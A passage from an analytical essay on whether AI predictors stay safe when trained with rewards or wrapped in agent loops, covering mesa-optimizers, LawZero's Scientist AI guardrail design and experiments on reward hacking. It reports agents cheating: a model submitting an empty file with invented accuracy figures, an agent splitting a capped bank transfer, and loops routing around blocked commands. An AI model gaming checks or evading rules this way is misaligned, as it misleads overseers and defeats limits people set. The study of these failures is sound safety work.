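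Reinforcement learning can act like a prompt that asks for success. Developers often add a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model $p_0$ as measured by KL divergence. Hubinger and colleagues cite a proof by Korbak and colleagues that the ideal result of such training is

$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for output $x$. This is Bayes' rule, with the reward in the place of evidence. In the contest, let a top score earn 1 and anything else 0. With $\beta = 1$, the share of exploits rises from 1% to about 2%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 33%, almost as high as with the prompt.

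The formula describes the network's outputs but not how the network computes them. Hubinger and colleagues think it is plausible but uncertain that a model remains a predictor after training on human ratings. The training might instead turn the parts that predict agents into parts that choose the model's own actions, in which case careful prompting would no longer make it safe.

### Search inside the network

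The second way search can return is through a trained network that does its own searching, whatever the prompt. In their 2019 paper on learned optimization, Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training algorithm the base optimizer. They warn that safety properties of the base optimizer may not transfer to the mesa-optimizer. Pre-training might therefore produce a network that optimizes for outcomes in the world, even if the training algorithm does not.

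Any strong predictor probably does some internal search. The 2023 paper argues that a model predicting tomorrow's posts on a website can't work out the whole world in detail, so it has to choose which parts to work out. That makes it a mesa-optimizer "in some capacity". Searching for an efficient way to predict is different from searching for ways to change the world, but the first could lead to the second. To solve a hard sub-problem, a predictor might search through possible algorithms and run one that pursues a harmful goal. An agent with good values would try to avoid running such an algorithm, but a pure predictor's objective gives it no reason to.

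Training could also produce a network that has a long-term goal of its own and predicts well only because the training algorithm would otherwise change it. During training, its outputs would look the same as those of a network that only predicts text.

Hubinger and colleagues think this is less likely with prediction than with other training goals, mainly because prediction is a simple goal. A capable network needs a detailed model of the world whatever its goal. Given that model, "predict what the cameras record" takes little more to specify, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot. A network is more likely to learn a hidden goal if that goal is much simpler than the intended one, and few goals are much simpler than prediction. Pre-training also rewards only the next prediction, so it doesn't directly reward a network for caring about the future.

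However, a model has to represent long-term planning to predict people who plan, and later training could put that representation to other uses. The simplicity argument also has a weakness, because the network must learn exactly what its cameras are, including how they would work in situations that training never covered. Hubinger and colleagues want tools that let developers inspect what a network has learned.

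### Comparisons before and after further training

A clean test would apply reinforcement learning to a copy of a base model and give the original and the copy the same opportunities to cheat. Some of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes close to this, but it is limited.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two models that DeepSeek built from the same pre-trained network. The multi-step tasks involved files and code, and each could be done honestly. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, cheated in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to submit a trained model. It read the program that would check its work, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

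However, V3 is not a base model, and the two models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so Thaman treats the result as an association. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also went through reinforcement learning, yet they never cheated on the standard tasks.

Two other papers measured models before and after training them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a small test bed where they could earn reward by cheating, then looked for cheating on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) started with two models already trained to follow rules of character, and used programming problems with tests that a program can pass only by cheating.

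| Comparison | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
| *Countdown-Code*, Qwen3-8B (before and after RL) | 3% | 17% |
| *It's Just a Small Weapon*, training that rewards cheating | Rare | 52% and 13% |
| *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ordinary coding tasks | Rare | 0.5% and 6.4% |

(The rise for Qwen2.5 also includes a round of training on synthetic examples.)

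The last two rows are the most informative because they separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of flaws in what it rewards. Training on ordinary coding tasks produced much less cheating than training on tasks that rewarded it, and it reduced cheating below its starting level on a second set of impossible problems. This suggests that loopholes in the reward matter more than the use of rewards itself. This fits with *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, in which Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large models on coding tasks that could be gamed and both learned to cheat on new kinds of tasks as well.

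None of these "before" models is a plain text predictor. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) notes that major model families began to include reinforcement learning by default after DeepSeek-R1, so its experiments use models from late 2024. Those models had still been trained to follow instructions. Base models are also awkward to test. When Hubinger and colleagues tried some of their prompts on an early base model, they got mostly repetition and memorised text, so a base model that doesn't cheat may not have attempted the task.

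There is even less evidence on deception and goal pursuit. Anthropic (2026) tested for harmful behaviour in simulated workplaces, but the 14 models it lists are all deployed assistants. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only two studies on self-preservation. It calls the hypothesis "weakly plausible" because both studies used scenarios so pointed that the models may have been responding to the set-up.

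The best evidence about prediction itself points the other way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about badly behaved AIs made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved ones cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The effects shrank after further training but did not disappear. A model can therefore pick up bad behaviour from text alone, without any reward for results. (LawZero's remedy is to have the predictor treat such text as evidence of what people say, not as something to imitate.)

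### Ordinary answers, and what it costs to want better ones

The best defence of text predictors is that ordinary people mostly give ordinary answers. In the contest, a user who asks for a typical solution gets an exploit 1% of the time. The risk grows as the prompt demands a better result. The top-score row in the table below repeats the earlier example, and the other rows use more invented figures.

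| Result named in the prompt | Exploiting authors who reach it | Other authors who reach it | Chance of an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1% |
| A pass | 90% | 60% | 1.5% |
| A top score | 50% | 1% | 34% |
| A record score | 50% | 0.1% | 83% |

The last row assumes that a record is harder to reach honestly but no harder to reach by cheating. This is realistic for many tasks, but not all. If the contest had a perfect checker, for example, exploits would fail at every level. Thaman found the same pattern in trained agents. When the honest work became harder and the available shortcuts stayed the same, cheating rose in all 13 models. DeepSeek-V3's cheating rate, for instance, rose from 0.6% to 3.9%.

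If a user asks for work better than any human has done, the answer depends on how the model extrapolates beyond its training data, which training never tested. Hubinger and colleagues limit what they ask of the model for another reason. They want it to predict only human authors, and if asked for something that no group of people could do, it will almost certainly predict an AI instead. They hope the model can safely do as much as a group of very capable people could in perhaps five years under perfect conditions, and they hope to use that work to make the next generation of systems safe. They also advise users to raise their demands gradually and stop when the answers stop improving, because more extravagant prompts then add risk without any benefit.

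Splitting a big request into small ones doesn't avoid the ceiling. Suppose a user asks for a year of research, pastes the result into a new prompt and asks for the next year's. The second prompt describes a world where a year's work appeared overnight, which makes an AI author more likely. Separate requests that don't build on each other avoid this problem, but the model may still have a small chance of imitating a hostile AI in each answer. The chance that at least one answer does so then grows with the number of requests, just as a design search is more likely to turn up a loophole when it draws more candidates.

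## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without regard to consequences

A model trained to predict text learns what people would write, and people often write to sell something, win an argument or please a reader. Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero want a predictor that learns from the same text but estimates whether statements are true. They call the design Scientist AI, after an idealised theorist who explains data and has no stake in how events turn out.

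In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues described a system with two parts, a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. They hoped scientists would use the system for research, companies would use it to check what AI agents were about to do, and AI researchers would use it to build smarter systems more safely. To stop its forecasts from influencing events, they suggested that it predict what would happen in a simulated world where it doesn't exist or has no effect.

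In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues divided agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, and intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence and limit the other two. But the system is meant to answer questions, which is already an affordance, so most of the safety has to come from the lack of goals.

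Bengio and colleagues published a formal argument for this in June 2026 and revised it in July.

### Recording who said what

The first step is contextualization, which rewrites the training data so that every record is true. Some records are factual observations, which are direct measurements, program outputs or proven statements. Most text is instead recorded as a communication act, which states that a named source said something at a certain place and time. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it can become the true statement that Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!"

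Suppose a drug company announces that its new pill cures colds, and a thousand websites copy the announcement. An ordinary language model learns to write that the pill cures colds. Scientist AI's data would record only that the company made this claim and that the websites repeated it. The predictor then has to explain why the company made the claim, perhaps because the pill works or because the company just wants to sell it.

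Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose one such pill in ten works. A company with a working pill makes the announcement 95% of the time, and a company with a useless one makes it 80% of the time. The announcement then raises the probability that the pill works from 10% to only about 12%. If a trial then measures a benefit, which happens with 90% of working pills and 5% of useless ones, the probability rises to 70%. The thousand copies don't change this probability, because websites would have copied the announcement whether or not the pill worked.

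This kind of updating defines the training target, called the Bayesian posterior:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $y$ is the statement, $x$ is the context, and $D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ records. The prior $P_0$ gives the probabilities before the data are taken into account, and it favours theories with short descriptions. The trained network's estimate is $Q(y \mid x)$. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if it aims at this target and its answers don't depend on their consequences. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are misleading.

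In history or psychology, nearly all records are claims, so the predictor might get little practice at judging facts. The training therefore requires that, for every record of someone claiming X, the possible hidden causes include "X is true" and the predictor give that statement a probability.

Users can then ask either what a person would say or whether a statement is true. According to *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), the first question gets the kind of answer a base model gives, and the second gets the system's own estimate. In the programming contest with the flawed scorer, a user could avoid the exploits by asking whether a particular program is correct, but would first have to find a program to ask about.

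LawZero has specified what contextualization should achieve but has not published a finished method for it. Sorting statements into facts and attributed claims will require judgment, and a false claim recorded as fact would do more damage than one attributed to its source. Bengio and colleagues want to check for suspicious records and make the system more cautious where the data may contain such mistakes.

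### The explainer and the guardrail

The predictor can answer a question directly or with the help of an explainer, a second trained model that proposes hidden causes. The predictor estimates how likely each proposed cause is, and the system averages the predictor's answers over several sets of causes. For example, if the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. The predictor may be able to evaluate the steps of the sketch even if it couldn't evaluate the conjecture directly.

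Fornasiere and colleagues call these two parts the generator and the estimator, and say that the generator doesn't have to be neutral. It can produce misleading arguments as long as the estimator evaluates them without bias, much as a mathematician can check a proof by someone she doesn't trust. This should work well when an argument contains a false step, but probably less well when every step is sound and the argument omits an important cause, because the estimator then has only its initial estimate of whatever is missing.

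Ordinary software, the scaffold, decides which answers to release. Before releasing one, it uses the predictor as a guardrail by asking how likely a specified harm is if the system gives the answer and if it gives none. Let these probabilities be $p_1$ and $p_0$. The scaffold compares their log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the scaffold withholds the answer. With an invented threshold of 0.5, the rule works like this.

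| Chance of harm with no answer | Chance of harm with the answer | $\Delta$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.18 | Release |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.10 | Withhold |
| 20% | 25% | 0.29 | Release |

The answer in the last row adds five percentage points to the chance of harm. The rule still allows it because the rule measures the change in the odds, and the odds were already high. Designers could lower the threshold or add a limit on the absolute increase. The rule also assumes that silence is safe, which may be false if a doctor urgently needs to know a dose. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis.

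The designers also have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They say an imperfect definition is good enough because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. That is reasonable for a predictor that isn't looking for gaps in the definition, but less reasonable once an agent is searching for actions the guardrail will allow.

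### What training may not reward

The proposal centres on consequence-invariant training, which forbids rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting a predictor because of the consequences of using its answers. The ban covers actual consequences as well as those the developers only predict or want. It applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing a checkpoint, which is a copy of the network saved during training.

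Suppose a laboratory has saved 20 checkpoints. It may keep the one that best fits the fixed dataset, but it must not release all 20, wait a month and keep the one with the most accurate forecasts, because that checkpoint might have done well by making its forecasts come true. Krueger and colleagues' outer loop selected learners in this way and produced ones that exploited their influence. Training without regard to consequences also rules out selecting for good consequences, such as favouring a predictor because using it would reduce disease.

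Training may still teach the network to predict consequences. It can penalise a wrong estimate of how a vaccine would affect an epidemic, as long as it doesn't reward the network for changing the epidemic. Developers can add observations of what happened after people used the predictor to the dataset for a new training run, but they can't use those observations to choose between predictors. Companies may find this restriction hard to follow, because they normally keep the version of a product that served customers best.

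Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Let $\sigma$ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probabilities. Applying it to a predictor $Q$ gives a relabelled predictor $\sigma Q$. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such $\sigma$,

$$J(\sigma Q) = J(Q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = T(Q \to Q')$$

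where $J$ is the training loss and $T(Q \to Q')$ is the probability that one step of training turns the predictor $Q$ into $Q'$. Imagine that the future holds either a red outcome or a blue one, equal in every other respect. If one predictor's answers tend to bring about red and its mirror image's answers tend to bring about blue, training must treat the two alike. A reward for red breaks the rule, because swapping the colours would change the score.

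They illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right at random, where forecasting a move to the right makes that move more likely. If swapping left and right leaves a predictor unchanged, the predictor can't steer the marker to position 10 from wherever it starts, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −10. It could still steer the marker to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in the same place.

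So the symmetry rules out some kinds of steering but not others. How much it rules out depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. They are also still working out how the mathematical definition relates to the plain ban. Real alternatives, such as a company's success or failure, rarely mirror each other neatly, so it isn't clear how much protection the definition adds.

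### A bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training never rewards steering, it could produce a predictor that steers by accident, so Bengio and colleagues try to limit the probability of this.

They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit. The comparison is with a system that never answers, and the limit applies to the whole period of use. They then sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss and prove that, at every step of training,

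$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' parameters are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within any band.

In this invented example, $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 100.

| Training loss | Chance that training is in this band | Dangerous share before training | Largest dangerous share during training |
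|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Medium | 50% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 30% | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 50,000 |

$R_{\text{shell}}$ comes from the middle row and is one in a million, so the bound is one in 10,000. Weighting each band by its probability gives a lower figure, about one in 17,000, because the bound treats every band as if it were the worst. If training could multiply the dangerous share by a million, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

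The proof generalizes the weighted average in this example. It takes a few lines, assuming $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists, so the main question is whether the two factors are small.

#### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In his talk, Bengio compared this to winning at Go with random moves. If one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 good moves, the probability of winning is about $0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$.

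The formal paper gives a similar example of a mental-health support chatbot. To harm 100 users, the chatbot might need the guardrail to misjudge 100 conversational turns with each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is $10^{-20000}$.

However, a neural network's errors are not independent. Suppose one predictor in a million, within some band, fails to classify slow manipulation as harmful. That single flaw will cause all 10,000 errors, so $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least one in a million. Adding more users or conversations doesn't make this less likely. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the errors needed for harm are ones that many networks with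 similar loss tend to make.

#### Why training might not favour them

The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training uses no information about which predictors are dangerous. It uses only how well each predictor fits the data and which way its parameters should move, so it could favour dangerous predictors only if danger happened to correlate with that information.

Training could still, for example, favour networks that contain a general-purpose planner, because a planner helps to predict people who plan. If those networks were also more likely to have hidden goals, $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be large even though no reward depended on consequences. Bengio and colleagues propose to test for such connections by comparing networks with similar loss to see whether the quantities visible to training predict which of them have dangerous traits.

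Measuring the two factors directly looks very difficult. An untrained network almost never predicts well, so drawing networks at random would put too few in the low-loss bands to count the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Adversarial testing could not prove that dangerous predictors are rare, but it could refute that claim by finding many of them in one band.

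#### Assumptions behind the result

| Step in the safety case | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound holds if $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists | Proved |
| Training multiplies the dangerous share by only a small factor | Argued informally |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | Argued informally |
| The guarded system would be safe if the predictor matched the posterior exactly | Assumed |
| With more computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
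| The predictor understands factual statements as people intend them | Assumed, with supporting arguments |

The guardrail checks each answer separately, but small increases in risk can add up over many answers. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.5, and the increases simply add. A thousand answers then raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%.

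If the perfect predictor would exceed the safety limit, most predictors very close to it probably would too. The share of dangerous predictors in the lowest-loss band could then be close to 1, which would make the bound useless. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave its design for later work.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the formal paper, claims that this approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is partly right, since a predictor that understates a risk is also inaccurate. But a rare error may barely change the average loss. If questions about harm carry 1% of the training weight, and the critical ones carry a thousandth of that, getting every critical question wrong affects only one part in 100,000 of the total weight. Bengio and colleagues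 require safety questions to have more than negligible weight, which helps only if the developers know which questions will matter. LawZero also says in the announcement that the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

### Objections from the authors' own list

#### Forecasts that change events

The predictor treats releasing an answer as an action with effects. For the startup founder, the system would estimate the chance of success if it announces 10%, if it announces 90%, and so on. None of these estimates gives the predictor a reward for making success or failure happen. If several forecasts would be accurate once announced, the scaffold picks one by a rule that people have written down and can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits least about the future.

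This is an improvement because it moves the choice out of the trained network and into code that people can read. But a badly written rule could still ruin the founder's company. The system also has to predict what would happen after announcements it never makes, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

#### A hidden optimizer

Training could produce a network that searches internally for ways to reach a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound applies whatever the source of the danger. They argue that such a network would have to make coordinated errors about safety to cause a major harm, and that networks that make such errors are rare.

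They add that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it can't store the state of a plan. This makes some schemes harder, but a network can be consistent without memory because it uses the same parameters to answer every question. If those parameters lead it to understate one kind of risk, it will do so in every conversation. The bound covers such a network, but relies on the assumptions that few networks are like it and that training doesn't favour them.

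Explanations offer another check, because people can read any argument from the explainer that the predictor relies on, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. This should expose a plan stated in words. Bengio and colleagues accept that it may miss a network that generally produces good explanations but misleads on a few critical questions.

#### Getting the system to tell what it knows

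Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out internally. A network trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports might detect tumours that radiologists miss and still output "no tumour", because a radiologist would have written that.

Contextualization partly addresses this. The system keeps "a radiologist would report a tumour" separate from "there is a tumour", so users can ask for the second. Bengio doesn't claim that this solves ELK, and aims for a weaker property. He explains it with a system that labels statements true, false or unknown. The system may label a statement "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer, but with enough data and computing power, it should not be confident of something false. A guardrail can block an action when the answer is "unknown".

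Future harms are seldom certain enough to call true or false, so Bengio turns claims about them into claims about probability. Whether a plan will cause an accident is uncertain, but given the data and the prior, the statement "the probability of an accident is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false.

Asked at the talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of hidden variables would drift. For example, the statement "this drug is safe" might come to mean "experts call this drug safe". The two would agree on most training data but differ on the new drugs people wanted to ask about. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether the predictor's answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements, and whether it keeps claims separate from facts. These checks would catch inconsistent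 confusions but might miss a consistent one, because a predictor that always treated "safe" as "experts call it safe" could still give the same answers across translations.

#### Too little data and computing power

No computer can calculate the full posterior, so the predictor will only approximate it. Users can allow for the error with a margin. For example, if the estimate is never off by more than two percentage points, an estimate below 3% means the posterior is below 5%.

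But the accuracy results cover only the questions people typically ask once the system is in use, and they hold only in the limit as data and computing power increase. With finite data and computing power, the predictor may be confident and badly wrong on some rare questions. Ordinary users may never ask those questions, but an agent looking for ways past the guardrail might find them quickly.

Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution. More computing power should bring the predictor closer to that solution, but the solution is only the best conclusion from the available data, so it may be wrong. If nobody has recorded what a new chemical does to the liver, the posterior may remain uncertain no matter how much computing power is used. An honest system would then report the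 uncertainty, and a cautious guardrail would withhold many useful answers.

### What LawZero has built so far

No complete Scientist AI appears to exist. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that work was under way and that LawZero was evaluating components at increasing scale. The formal paper reports no experiments and leaves empirical tests to later work. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that it would train and evaluate core components using computing resources donated by Nvidia. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, still describe the design in terms of its requirements.

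LawZero's first product may be more modest. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail companies could attach to their existing models. Saine, an employee, said a completely new model would come "maybe at the end".

Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent about to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the surrounding software would compare those estimates with set limits. They give the predictor a more cautious role than the phrase "safe by design" suggests, placing it among several other protections, including restricted permissions, independent checks and monitoring that the agent can't influence.

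The current formal argument also does not cover a guardrail made by retraining an ordinary language model. Bengio and colleagues start the predictor from random parameters because a random network has no coherent goals, whereas a language model has already learned to imitate people, including their goals. The researchers say experiments with a retrained model could still provide evidence about whether the new training makes it more accurate and safer.

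### What the argument leaves out

The safety case covers goals that arise inside one predictor, but not people who use honest answers to do harm. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access, allow the public to ask only factual questions, and forbid questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. But whether a given recipe produces LSD is a factual question, so the ban alone won't stop someone who already has a few recipes from asking which ones work. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore have another copy of the system screen questions for likely harm.

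The argument also does not cover unintentional mistakes. A predictor that wrongly classifies one bridge as safe may cause deaths without any coordinated pattern of errors. The argument does not cover predictors that influence one another either, as when two companies' oracles forecast the same prices.

Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has designed the data or the prior to steer the system. When a listener at Bengio's talk asked about attackers who plant false text in the training data, Bengio replied that the system would record such text as something written on a website, which is much less harmful than recording it as fact. He added that developers would have to secure the process that collects and labels the data.

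The most important exclusion for loophole-seeking concerns agents. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host Rob Wiblin raised the criticism that a predictor is too easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then choose the action with the highest probability. The hospital planner chose its plans this way, and it ranked a harmful plan first even though its predictions were accurate.

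Bengio agreed that a predictor can become an agent like this and said that LawZero now plans to build one. The program would query the predictor about a safety goal as well as the user's goal, and the system would reject questions when its confidence in its own estimate was too low. He said the main danger is that if developers separately train the part that chooses actions, and it becomes much smarter than the guardrail, it could learn to propose actions that the guardrail wrongly approves.

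## Question-answerers placed inside agent software

An oracle or a predictor becomes part of an agent when somebody writes a program that keeps asking it what to do next. The program, called a scaffold or wrapper, has only four jobs:

1. Send the model a goal, a list of commands it may use and a record of what has happened so far, and ask for the next command.
2. Run the command.
3. Add the result to the record.
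4. Ask again, until the model reports success or the time runs out.

The practice spread in 2023 with free programs such as AutoGPT, which let a user type in a goal and leave a language model to work on it. Current test software can be just as simple. In the loop Thaman used to compare 13 models, each model reads its instructions, writes a command, receives the output and continues until it finishes or 15 minutes have passed.

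A question-answering model can become part of an agent without being changed. It can still answer one question at a time and remember nothing, because the surrounding program, called a scaffold, stores the goal and the history and sends them back with every question. Because the scaffold supplies memory, the system loses a protection against long schemes that LawZero attributes to a predictor's lack of memory.

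Suppose the hospital manager connects an honest question-answerer to the patient records. Her program asks which command is most likely to reduce the recorded wait, and the best answer is one that deletes patients who missed a call. The database rejects the command because deleting patients needs special permission. The program asks again with the error message included, and the most accurate answer is now the best command that doesn't need permission, such as one that changes registration dates. Both answers are correct replies to factual questions, but together they amount to a search for the nearest unblocked strategy. The manager had to read and ban each plan when the planner only printed them, but here the error message rules out the blocked command without anyone having to read it.

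Repetition also makes tricks more common, even if the model proposes them no more often than before. Suppose 5% of its answers are tricks that always pass the test, and a fraction $s$ of its honest answers pass. If the loop stops at the first success, the chance that it ends with a trick is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95\,s}$$

| Honest answers that pass | Single answers that are tricks | Loops that end with a trick |
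|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% | 21% |
| 2% | 5% | 72% |
| None | 5% | 100% |

These figures are for a loop with no limit on attempts. With a limit of ten, the impossible task in the last row would end with a trick 40% of the time. A real model also gets its earlier failures as input, which could lead it to try tricks sooner or to give up.

### When a person closes the loop

*From AGI to ASI* counts an oracle in lasting contact with the world as an agent, even without a scaffold, because its text is a form of action. Bengio and colleagues similarly conceded in 2025 that an oracle can be viewed as an agent that interacts with the world indirectly, because its answers inform people who act. They wrote that this would be worrying if the oracle had goals in the world.

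This definition is reasonable, but we can't use it to determine whether the oracle chooses its text for its effects. A program that predicts the weather every day is also in lasting contact with the world, and nobody worries that it chooses its forecasts to influence the weather.

A user can still do the scaffold's job by hand, asking what to try, trying it, reporting what happened and asking again. If she follows every answer, she carries out the same search more slowly. The main protection is that she might stop when an answer involves falsifying a date.

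The loop can also be hidden inside a system that looks like a plain oracle to its user. In the formal model from *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, such a system can carry hidden state from one question to the next, so the same question may later get a different kind of answer.

### The same model with and without a loop

To find out how much the loop contributes, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks twice, once allowing only a single answer and once letting it work in a loop. Several experiments come close to this.

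The simplest such setup uses no tools. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model wrote an essay, a second scored it and gave written feedback, and the first revised it for another round of scoring. Nobody retrained either model. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose without a matching rise in human experts' ratings. The loop was therefore exploiting the judge's mistakes, much as a design search does. The effect was smaller with GPT-4. It was also smaller with GPT-3.5 when the writer and judge saw different histories.

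In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two open models in a simulated bank, both as chatbots that could only reply and as agents with a command for making transfers. In both roles, the models received the same requests and the bank's rules, which capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get round the cap. In one example, when asked to transfer $2,000 to correct an internal error, the chatbot refused because of the cap, while the agent made two transfers of $1,000.

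Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules when used as a chatbot, but as an agent it broke them, or tried to, in 63% of ordinary requests and 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B followed the rules on ordinary requests but broke them in 76% of the requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment.

The comparison is weaker than it looks from these numbers. A chatbot with no transfer command can't make a forbidden transfer, so the experiment compares what a model writes with what it does. For some kinds of request, Mistral's written advice also broke the rules up to 18% of the time, although the abstract reports perfect compliance for both models. The example is also odd, because the agent's first move when the software was set to block forbidden transfers was to attempt the full $2,000. It had received no feedback by then, and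 the researchers had turned off random variation in its answers, so the two versions should have started the same way. One or two commands are enough to break the bank's rules, so the experiment tests the effect of having a tool more than the effect of looping.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found a much smaller effect. It tested six leading models on questions about bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored more than 60,000 answers. A ReAct loop, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. A scaffold that used several agents lowered it by the same amount. A third scaffold, which splits each question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Splitting usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so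 the copies were answering a different question from the one in the test.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. On the same sycophancy questions, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Both sets of results could be right. A model answering a test question inside a loop has no outcome to bring about in the world and no failed attempt to work around, so it has little to search through. Gringras's results do rule out the idea that wrapping a model in software always makes it less safe, but they don't show that good answers to test questions predict good behaviour in an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's account of what it would do may differ from what it does in a scaffold, and that good behaviour learned in one scaffold may not carry over to another.

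#### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) come closest to the relevant comparison in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function that recognises prime numbers to reject 7. They told the models to follow the instructions, so passing every test requires cheating.

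Letting agents submit several times and see which tests had failed, instead of submitting only once, raised their average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on tasks from real software projects. It also raised their success rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%.

But an agent with a single submission was already in a loop, because it could run commands and read the results before submitting. The five-point difference therefore measures the effect of feedback on submissions, not of looping as a whole. Zhong and colleagues also varied the number of submissions on short programming puzzles, where their simplest scaffold provides no tools, but their averages are for the software projects.

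Scaffolds with more tools led to more cheating on the software projects, and for most models on the puzzles too. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because developers mostly train these models in scaffolds with tools. If so, some of the apparent effect of the scaffold is an effect of training.

The instructions and the model mattered more than extra submissions. Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% with the same loop and puzzles. Thaman's models also cheated at very different rates, although they all ran in an identical loop. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents on data-analysis tasks with planted shortcuts. But those agents ran in different scaffolds, so the result can't separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it.

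All of these experiments used models that developers had trained to follow instructions, and often to get results. None of them tested what a scaffold does to a non-agentic predictor. That would require giving a model trained only to predict text the same tasks twice, first allowing it a single answer and then running it in a loop.

### The agent incidents of 2026

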